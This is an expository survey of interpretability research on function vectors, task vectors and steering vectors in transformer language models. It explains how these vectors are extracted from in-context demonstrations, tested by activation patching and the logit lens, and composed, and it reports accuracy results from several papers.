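# Function vectors, in-context vectors and behavioral steering vectors: one line of research or two

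## Background: in-context learning and adding vectors to a model's activations

Function vectors, in-context vectors and steering vectors are lists of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal calculations to change what it writes. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. The technique took shape in 2023 among people with different aims. Some wanted to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, so they looked inside the model for a vector that represents the task. Others wanted to control the topic, tone or honesty of the model's text, so they looked for a vector that would change the text in the way they wanted. Both kinds of vector are added to the same part of the same kind of network, but it is harder to say whether they belong to one line of research or two.

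### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and models differ in how they divide a text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

The model first turns every token into a vector of *d* numbers (1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention heads and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron. The heads and the feed-forward block each compute an output of *d* numbers, which the layer adds to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream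 and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange their results through it.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next, at the last token of the prompt, as

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its attention head $j$, and $J$ is the number of heads per layer. $\mathbf{h}_\ell$, $m_\ell$ and $a_{\ell j}$ are all vectors of *d* numbers. An "activation" is any such vector, at one layer and for one token. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model used in both lines of work, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in all.

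Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and only attention heads carry information between tokens. For a given token, a head takes the residual-stream vectors of that token and all earlier ones and multiplies each by a matrix to get a smaller vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then takes a weighted average of these smaller vectors and multiplies the result by a second matrix, which brings it back to *d* numbers. The weights in the average depend on the text, so at the end of a prompt a head may put almost all the weight on one token many lines earlier.

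The original description of the transformer concatenated the outputs of a layer's attention heads and multiplied them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results. Because the heads' outputs are added, a researcher can average one head's output over many prompts and sum it with the outputs of other heads, and the result is still a vector that can be added to the residual stream.

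After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies $\mathbf{h}_L$ by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. By then the residual stream of the last token has to hold whatever the next token depends on, including any task the model has inferred from the prompt. Much of the research on tasks therefore focuses on that position.

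### In-context learning and its control prompts

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3, used the name in-context learning for a model's ability to perform a task that only its prompt specifies. No weight changes in the process. Their definition took in tasks that the prompt describes in words; the research on vectors concentrates on tasks that it shows by example. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use this prompt as an illustration:

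> Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →

The right continuation is "Yellow". Each complete pair is a demonstration, and "Corn" is the query. The prompt doesn't say that the task is to name colors, so the model has to infer the rule from the two pairs. Brown and colleagues meant their term to be neutral on whether a model in such cases learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one from its training data.

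To test whether a vector carries a task, researchers need prompts that do not. The simplest is a zero-shot prompt, which holds the query and no demonstrations: "Corn →" and nothing else. A model has no particular reason to continue this with a color rather than a price or a translation. If it answers "Yellow" after the insertion of a vector, the vector has supplied something that the prompt lacked. One such answer proves little, since a vector could simply make "Yellow" more likely after any word, and so the tests run over many queries with different answers. (Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for prompts with a written instruction but no examples. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues leave out the instruction too.)

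A shuffled-label prompt randomly reassigns the outputs among the demonstrations, as in "Apple → Green, Lime → Red, Corn →". It has the same length, layout and vocabulary as the original prompt, but its pairs no longer follow the rule. If the model behaves differently on the two prompts, the difference comes from how the inputs are paired with the outputs.

However, shuffling the labels does not always remove the task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Shuffled prompts still show the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, which can be enough to convey the task. Film reviews randomly labeled "positive" or "negative" still show that the answer is one of those two words, and countries paired with the wrong capitals still show that the answer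 is a capital. Todd and colleagues, who rely on shuffled-label prompts, note that a model can guess some tasks from incorrect labels.

### Replacing an activation and adding to one

Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. Next, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this over layers, tokens or heads shows where the information is.

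Researchers studying in-context learning often patch activations from intact prompts into a prompt with shuffled labels. The change in the probability of the correct answer is the indirect effect of the patched component. This tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behavior, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For instance, if two heads do the same job, corrupting one may change nothing, even though either would be sufficient to restore the behavior.

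Addition leaves the existing activation in place and puts a vector on top of it:

$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) defines a steering vector as a vector added to the model's internal states during a run to push the output toward a desired trait, and notes that there are several ways to construct one.

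Patching discards what the model had computed at that spot about the current prompt, whereas adding a vector keeps it. Replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with another activation $\mathbf{g}$ is algebraically the same as adding $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{h}$ with a coefficient of one. But that difference changes with every prompt, while researchers normally compute a steering vector once and use the same vector for every prompt.

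The layer equation also shows what an added vector can do further on. Unrolled from the first layer to the last, it makes the final state the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all heads and feed-forward blocks. A vector added after layer $k$ joins that sum directly, as one more term. It also alters the input to every later component, and hence what those components add:

$$\mathbf{h}'_L = \mathbf{h}_L + \alpha v + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L}\Big(\Delta m_\ell + \sum_{j \le J} \Delta a_{\ell j}\Big)$$

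Ignoring the rescaling that models apply, the term $\alpha v$ raises and lowers the scores of the same words by the same amounts for every prompt. The $\Delta$ terms, which are the changes in later outputs, depend on the prompt, so they can turn "hot" into "cold" in one prompt and "cold" into "hot" in another. A vector added after the last layer produces no $\Delta$ terms, so the choice of layer determines how much of the network the vector can act through.

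Researchers find the layer and the coefficient by trial. Hendel and colleagues, who replace activations, try different layers on a development set. Todd and colleagues usually add the vector about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J), with an effective coefficient of one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), who aim to control the model's output in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, tune both settings and report that the coefficient is typically below 15 in absolute value. A negative coefficient pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

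*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed coefficient with one computed from the activation itself, so the steering strength varies from token to token. Differences in tuning can make comparisons between methods unfair. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), for example, reports the best accuracy over all layers and at least eight coefficients. This measures a vector's performance at its best setting, so it is comparable only with results for other methods tuned with the same search.

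### The logit lens

People can't directly read a vector of several thousand numbers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, proposed the logit lens, a way to interpret these vectors that takes little compute. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and lists the words with the highest scores. In one example, GPT-2 is continuing the text "We train GPT-3, an aut". The top candidate in the middle layers is the ending "oreceptor", and the correct "oregressive" replaces it only in later layers.

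The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still produce the same output, and the lens would then return nonsense. According to nostalgebraist, it works as well as it does because each layer adds a modest change to a running sum, which tends to keep the vectors at every layer in the same coordinates.

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues apply the same conversion to the vectors they extract, to see which words rank highest. Lincroft and colleagues caution that information the model relies on later may not appear among these top words. A vector that decodes to gibberish may therefore still have a strong effect on the output.

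### Two meanings of "task vector"

The term "task vector" is older than the work on activations. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, coined it for a difference between two sets of weights. They take a model's weights after fine-tuning, that is, further training on one task, and subtract the weights from before:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

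Adding $\lambda\tau$ to the weights of a model with the same architecture is meant to make it better at the task, and subtracting $\lambda\tau$ is meant to make it worse, which is useful when the task is something undesirable, such as writing toxic comments. The factor $\lambda$ scales the change to the weights, as the steering coefficient scales the change to activations.

Hendel and colleagues took the name "task vector" from earlier work on weight differences. They explain in a footnote that their vectors belong to activation space but have a similar motivation. An activation has *d* entries, while a weight difference has one for every weight in the model, which means billions in a large model. Adding a weight difference changes the model's response to every input until someone removes it, whereas inserting an activation affects only the run in which it is inserted.

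"Task vector" is still used in both senses, and *DeCoVec* (2026) sorts earlier work into weight-space and activation-space task vectors. From here on, "task vector" means the activation described by Hendel and colleagues. "Steering" is also ambiguous, since Ilharco and colleagues described their arithmetic on weights as a way of steering networks.

### Three senses in which the lines could have converged

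By 2026 the names no longer distinguish the two lines of work. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) treat "steering vectors", "task vectors" and "function vectors" as synonyms. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) lists function vectors, task vectors, in-context vectors and activation engineering as several lines of work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* calls its vectors function vectors but computes them by subtracting one average activation from another, which it describes as the standard recipe for steering. This usage may reflect a real merger of the two lines or only loose labeling.

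The lines of research could have converged on the same formula. Every method has a rule for building its vector and a rule for inserting it, so a reader can use algebra to check whether one method reduces to another. This kind of convergence is the easiest to establish but shows the least, because the sum $\mathbf{h} + \alpha v$ is the same operation whether $v$ stands for "give the antonym" or "be cheerful".

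To share a mechanism, the vectors would have to work through the same parts of the model, and adding one would have to start the same process that demonstrations in a prompt start. Only experiments inside models can show this. Matching outputs are not enough because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a vector can induce the behavior of a task without capturing the full mechanism of in-context learning. Vectors computed in different ways may still share a mechanism, since two calculations may arrive at nearly the same direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a single account of both phenomena but acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why steering works.

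Dates, citations and borrowed methods can show whether the researchers communicated. Matching formulas are not enough, because two groups can arrive at the same subtraction without having read each other. A citation shows that someone knew of a paper, but two groups can cite each other for years in their surveys of related work and still use separate methods and tests. Showing that one line of work changed the other requires a method, test or finding that the second took from the first.

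## How task vectors and function vectors are extracted from demonstrations

In October 2023, two groups reported that a single vector, taken from a prompt with demonstrations, can make a language model perform the demonstrated task in a prompt without demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and Google, called theirs a task vector, and Todd and colleagues, at Northeastern University, called theirs a function vector. Todd and colleagues write on their project page that the two findings were independent and that both preprints appeared on the same day.

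### A forerunner in the feed-forward blocks

In May 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick moved a function from one prompt to another in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model, while it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" after one demonstration. The top word changed from "Poland" at layer 18 to "Warsaw" at layer 19. The output of layer 19's feed-forward block caused the change, so they saved that output as a vector.

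The vector saved from the Poland prompt could have encoded either "Warsaw" or "capital of". The test was to insert it into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals. One prompt repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before another "China", so the model was about to write that word. When the vector replaced the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 23, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

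The effect was real but unreliable. The right capital became the top word in 21.3% of cases across all countries, although its average rank improved from about tenth to third. The vector for capitalizing a word succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the vector for putting a verb in the past tense succeeded in 7.8%. In GPT-J, only the capitalizing vector worked well.

These vectors act late in the network, after the model has retrieved the word that the function applies to. Merullo and colleagues also had to pick the layers by hand. The October papers describe a search in earlier layers for the point where the model has worked out the task but has not yet carried it out.

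### Splitting in-context learning in two

Hendel and colleagues began with a comparison to ordinary machine learning. A conventional learning algorithm turns a training set into parameters, such as the coefficients of a linear classifier, and from then on it needs only the parameters. A transformer doesn't have to work this way. The demonstrations are still in the prompt when it processes the query, so it could, for example, look for the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt its answer. The hypothesis was that models nevertheless do something close to conventional learning:

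$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta(S))$$

Here $S$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ is the query and $T$ is the model's output for the two together. The model first compresses the demonstrations into a task vector, $\theta(S)$, and then uses $f$ to apply that vector to the query. Hendel and colleagues proposed that the first $L$ layers compute $\theta(S)$ at the last token of the prompt, the arrow after the query, and that the remaining layers compute $f$.

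A normal run can't test this, because the two parts are mixed up. The early layers can read the query, so the state at the arrow may contain information about that query as well as the task. The later layers can read the demonstrations, so they may get the answer without using $\theta(S)$ at all. The procedure deals with both problems:

1. Give the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and save the state of the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta(S)$. It can't contain anything about the real query, "Corn", which is not in the prompt.
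2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone. After layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's state with $\theta(S)$.
3. Let the remaining layers finish. They can still read "Corn" from its own position, but there are no demonstrations left to read.

Hendel and colleagues first considered blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but the model performed poorly. When they varied $L$, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, even though these had between 28 and 60 layers.

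"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested task vectors on seven models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and on 18 tasks. The tasks involved manipulating letters and lists, translating, changing word forms and answering factual questions. With the task vector, the models kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

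The averages cover a wide range, as a few rows from the full results of Hendel and colleagues show:

| Model and task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, country to capital | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GPT-J, next letter of the alphabet | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-J, uppercase to lowercase | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
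| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The vector did better on the next-letter task than the demonstrations it came from. Spanish translation mostly failed to transfer in the small Pythia model. The last row is weak evidence because LLaMA 30B already gives the first item of a list without demonstrations.

If $\theta(S)$ represents the task, it shouldn't depend much on which demonstrations or which dummy query were used to compute it. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, and in a two-dimensional projection each task formed its own cluster.

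### Demonstrations of one task, vector of another

The main test removes the demonstrations from the second run, so it shows that the later layers can perform the task with the task vector alone, but not that they rely on it when demonstrations are available. To test that, Hendel and colleagues used LLaMA-style prompts with demonstrations of task A and overwrote the state at the last arrow with a task vector for task B, where both tasks take the same kind of input.

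In one pair, the demonstrations put English verbs into the past tense ("go" → "went"), while the vector came from prompts that turned them into gerunds ("go" → "going"). Without the vector, the model gave the past tense with an accuracy of 0.96. With the vector inserted, it gave the gerund with an accuracy of 0.95, despite the past-tense demonstrations. Accuracy on the vector's task was lower in the other two pairs. It was 0.77 for capitalizing a letter when the demonstrations gave the next letter, and 0.78 for giving the first item of a list when the demonstrations gave the last.

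Three pairs of simple tasks are a small sample. Still, the result is hard to explain if the later layers recompute the task from the demonstrations, because the demonstrations were in the prompt and pointed to a different answer.

Hendel and colleagues also decoded the task vectors with the logit lens. In LLaMA 13B, the top twenty words for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", and those for the country-to-capital vector included "capital" and "cities". The words describing the tasks had not appeared in the prompts. The lists were less readable for other models. In Pythia 12B, the country-to-capital vector decoded mostly to single letters, yet it raised accuracy on that task from 0.19 to 0.58.

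### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues began similarly, by averaging the last-token state over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms and adding the average to the state of a zero-shot prompt. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym in 24.3% of cases. The average state evidently encoded the task, but it also included the summed output of every attention head and feed-forward block up to that layer, most of which may have nothing to do with antonyms.

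To get a cleaner vector, they looked for the components that bring the task to the last token. Only attention heads can do that, so they left out the feed-forward blocks. The first step is to compute each head's average output for each task. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$ and task $t$, this is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

where $P_t$ is a set of 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, all of which the model answers correctly, and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the head's output at the last token of prompt $p$.

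The second step measures each head's indirect effect. The researchers run the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$ and replace the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The notation $f(\tilde p)[y]$ stands for the probability the model assigns to the correct answer $y$ after the prompt. As an invented example, suppose a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled antonym prompt that ends in "hot". If swapping one head's output raises this probability to 0.14, the head's indirect effect on that prompt is 0.04.

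A single prompt could give a misleading result, so Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task, then over all the tasks the model could perform when given demonstrations. GPT-J had 18 such tasks and 448 attention heads, so this took about 200,000 patched runs.

No single head was decisive, since the strongest one in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by about 0.053 on average, and the strongest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by about 0.037. The heads with the largest effects were few and clustered mostly in the early-middle and middle layers. At the last token, they put most of their attention weight on the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "Red" and "Green" in the color prompt.

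The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top heads, a set written $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The method uses the same heads for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and capitals differ only because the heads' average outputs differ between the two sets of prompts.

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used ten heads because adding more helped little on most tasks. They used 20 for Llama 2 7B and 100 for Llama 2 70B, roughly in proportion to the number of heads in the model. In a model that handles images as well as text, however, *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at six to twelve heads and then gradually declined as weaker heads were added to the sum.

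### Adding the sum at one layer

A function vector adds the outputs of heads from different layers to the residual stream all at once, at the last token and at a single layer, usually layer 9 for GPT-J. Some outputs are therefore added earlier than they normally would be. For example, one of GPT-J's top ten heads is in layer 24, so the vector adds that head's output fifteen layers early.

Adding the vector at a single layer works, according to Todd and colleagues, because nearby layers share roughly the same coordinates. As a check, they instead added each head's average output at that head's own layer, and accuracy was about the same on most tasks. The single-layer method also lets researchers add the vector at different layers to see where it stops working.

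Later papers have varied the procedure. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds the heads in much the same way, but sums their outputs for each prompt separately, without averaging across prompts, and tunes a scaling factor. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) applies the procedure to three models from the Llama 3 family, using 100 heads for each.

### Accuracy on prompts that do not show the task

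Todd and colleagues built a collection of more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalization, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top prediction matched the first token of the expected word. These are the average accuracies over the six tasks:

| Model and intervention | Shuffled-label prompts | Zero-shot prompts |
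|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, layer average added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, none | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector added | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, none | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot column shows the harder test, because a bare query contains almost no clues to the task. Shuffled prompts give Llama 2 70B enough information to get half the answers right without help, which is consistent with what Min and colleagues found about random labels.

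Todd and colleagues included only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is a share of those queries. Results without this filter were similar. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the function vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

The gap between 9.5% and 57.5% is the main argument for selecting heads. It probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the layer average does better at later layers. On antonyms it reached 24.3% at layer 12, about half of the function vector's 48.2%. A layer average also includes whatever all prompts have in common, which later work on mean-centring subtracts.

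Hendel and colleagues also used the whole last-token state and kept most of the in-context accuracy, whereas the layer average does badly. This may be because they replaced the existing state, while Todd and colleagues added to it. The two papers also used different tasks and prompt formats, and Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer, so we can't tell which vector is better by comparing their percentages.

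### Function vectors in ordinary sentences

All the vectors came from prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. To test whether the vectors depended on this layout, Todd and colleagues tried them in 20 others, where they raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, and then in ordinary sentences.

Given the sentence opening 'The word "x", means', with a query word in place of x, GPT-J normally continues with a definition. It produced an antonym within five tokens only 1.5% of the time on its own, compared with 55.2% with the antonym vector. In four other sentences, the rate with the vector was between 46.0% and 67.7%. The country-to-capital vector also worked in text about travel. After a sentence opening about a visit to Mongolia, GPT-J wrote about nomads on its own and about Ulaanbaatar with the vector.

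In these tests, the researchers added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. The vector sometimes affected the text after the one-word answer. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J correctly translated "knight" as "chevalier" and then kept writing in French. The demonstrations had shown only single words, so the vector captured something broader than the task, perhaps closer to "write French".

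### Whether the vector only promotes certain words

A function vector for capitals might only make the names of capitals more likely, with the model picking the right one because it already associates Poland with Warsaw. Decoding the vectors directly with the logit lens gives this some support. GPT-J's country-to-capital vector yields "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plural vector yields plural nouns. The antonym vector yields words related to opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", but the English-to-French vector yields nonsense.

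Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector works only by promoting the words it decodes to. They used optimization to find new vectors that decode to the same words with the same probabilities. One matched the top 100 words, and another matched the full vocabulary of about 50,000. If promoting words were all the function vector did, the new vectors should have worked as well as the original.

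| Task (GPT-J, zero-shot) | Function vector | Substitute, top 100 words | Substitute, all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words are not enough for most tasks. Capitals are a partial exception, perhaps because a list of capitals is much of what that vector has to supply. The last column is harder to interpret. The full-vocabulary substitutes for antonyms and French come close to the originals, but a GPT-J vector has only 4,096 entries, so a substitute that matches 50,000 probabilities has little room to differ from the original. It may reproduce most of the original vector, including parts that do more than promote words.

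A second experiment compared the words the vector decodes to with the words that became more likely after its insertion. When the query was "Syria", the country-to-capital vector raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9 and "London" by only 2.2, although "London" is among the top decoded words and "Damascus" is not. For "South Africa", the largest increase was for the first part of "Pretoria". The later layers must therefore combine the vector with the query.

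### Why a fixed offset cannot produce antonyms

The earlier paper, from May 2023, had pointed to an older idea about word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. In some embedding systems, the difference between "Warsaw" and "Poland" is close to the difference between "Beijing" and "China", so adding one fixed offset to a country's vector gives approximately the vector of its capital. Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors can't be offsets of this kind, and they use antonyms as proof.

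Suppose an offset $v$ turned every word into its opposite. Then

$$\mathrm{big} + v = \mathrm{small}, \qquad \mathrm{small} + v = \mathrm{big}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $\mathrm{big} + 2v = \mathrm{big}$, so $v$ is zero and "big" and "small" have the same embedding. Even if each sum only had to be closer to the opposite than to the original word, $v$ would have to point both from "big" toward "small" and from "small" toward "big", which is impossible. Yet adding a single antonym vector to GPT-J does turn words into their opposites.

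The same reasoning applies to any cyclic task. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday back to Monday, so seven copies of the offset would have to add up to zero. With the function vector for "next item", GPT-J output "Monday" for "Sunday" and "a" for "z". Without the vector, it repeated the query both times.

The proof rules out an offset on the embeddings themselves. Adding the vector at different layers provides evidence that the later layers compute the answer. Function vectors have their strongest effects in the early and middle layers, and the effect drops to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the network. An offset that promoted the answer directly would still work near the end. The effects of Merullo and colleagues' vectors are concentrated in the later layers, so the two papers probably found different stages of the same kind of computation. David Bau, a co-author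 of the function-vector paper, described the difference on his blog by saying that function vectors "trigger complex calculations" (Bau, 2023).

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it may be possible to build the vector for a new task out of existing ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns "Italy", First-Capital returns "Rome", and Last-Copy returns "France". The target, Last-Capital, should return "Paris", and the researchers composed its vector from the other three:

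$$v^{*}_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The formula makes sense if each vector is the sum of a part for the position in the list and a part for the operation. Writing the parts out gives (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which simplifies to last + capital. The extraction method doesn't guarantee that function vectors split up like this, so the accuracy of the composed vector tests whether they do.

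They compared the composed vector with a function vector extracted in the usual way from demonstrations of the target task, and with GPT-J's accuracy when it had ten demonstrations in the prompt. This time they scored all queries, including those that the model gets wrong in context:

| Task on the last item of a list (GPT-J) | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
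| Capital of the country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalize the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Composition succeeded most clearly on capitals, where the composed vector was right almost twice as often as the model with ten demonstrations and four times as often as the extracted vector. GPT-J may have had trouble inferring from the demonstrations that it had to find the last item and then give its capital. The composed vector removes the need for that inference because each of its components comes from a simpler task.

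On antonyms, the composed vector scored only 0.07, compared with 0.25 with demonstrations. The extracted vector scored even lower, so the arithmetic may not be the only cause. The same pattern appears at a higher level for past tenses, where GPT-J does the task well in context but neither vector gets it to do so. In French translation, the extracted vector was weak and the composed vector was weaker.

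Results from larger models don't follow a simple trend. For capitals, Llama 2 13B scored 0.86 with demonstrations, 0.73 with the extracted vector and 0.37 with the composed one. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector scored 0.94, higher than the 0.81 with demonstrations. The composed vector failed at French translation in all three models, scoring at most 0.17 even where demonstrations gave 0.84. Todd and colleagues claim only that the vectors compose "to some extent", which fits these results.

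### Simple tasks and short answers

Both papers study tasks that can be described in a few words. Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token outputs. They acknowledge that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector, and that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the task vector. Todd and colleagues also call their tasks relatively simple. Their main tests check only the first token of an answer, though their experiments with ordinary sentences let the model generate more.

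In GPT-J, function vectors also had little effect on zero-shot accuracy for some simple tasks, such as giving synonyms, naming an athlete's sport and labeling film reviews as positive or negative. Both groups could test only tasks that the models could do from demonstrations, and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, could not do many.

Attempts to reproduce the vectors in newer models have mostly succeeded. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) obtained working function vectors from Qwen3 models, using heads selected separately for each task, but could not get function vectors to induce tasks in Gemma3. In *One Task Vector is not Enough* (2025), Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina considered earlier task collections too small for general conclusions and assembled one with 3,096 tasks.

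A later paper, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposes that a task vector is equivalent to a single demonstration distilled from all those in the prompt. If so, inserting a task vector should help with tasks that one good example can convey, but fall short on tasks that need several.

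## How the model forms these vectors, and what one vector cannot carry

When a prompt contains ten demonstrations, the model must combine them into a single task vector or function vector. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced this process in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on five tasks. They found that in the lower layers, the tokens of each demonstration take in information from the demonstrations before it. In the middle layers, attention heads gather the demonstrations into one representation at the last token.

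### One contribution per example

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines the second step more closely. It covers ten tasks and six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To isolate demonstration $i$, the researchers blocked attention so that the last token could read only that demonstration and the query. Summing the outputs of the function-vector heads under this restriction gives a sub-vector, $v_i$. They then tested whether a weighted sum of sub-vectors reproduces the function vector of the whole prompt:

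$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each weight $w_i$ belongs to a position in the prompt and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925, and the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. According to the conference slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, adding the sum to zero-shot prompts recovered at least 97% of the accuracy that the actual vector gave.

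A head's output is by definition a weighted average over tokens, but the weights depend on the whole prompt, and hiding all but one demonstration could change them completely. The definition therefore didn't guarantee that one fixed set of $w_i$ would fit many different prompts. When the researchers repeated the fit with mismatched sub-vectors, it was worse.

Some demonstrations contribute more than others. The pair "let → let" could illustrate the past tense or copying, while "make → made" rules out copying. The researchers built prompts with about two ambiguous pairs for every clear one. In one test, the three clear demonstrations out of ten received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention. When the researchers cut the connections between demonstrations, that share fell to 32%. Most of the preference for clear examples therefore depends on the first of the two steps, in which demonstrations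 take in information from earlier ones. In ordinary prompts, where every pair is clear, this step mainly reduces a bias toward the most recent demonstrations.

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a "query" vector, computed from the current token, with a "key" vector from each earlier token. It then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values". To see which mattered, the researchers took queries and keys from either the intact model or the one with cut connections, did the same for values, and tested the function vectors from all four combinations. Most of the improvement came from the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. Changes to the values helped in some cases and hurt in others.

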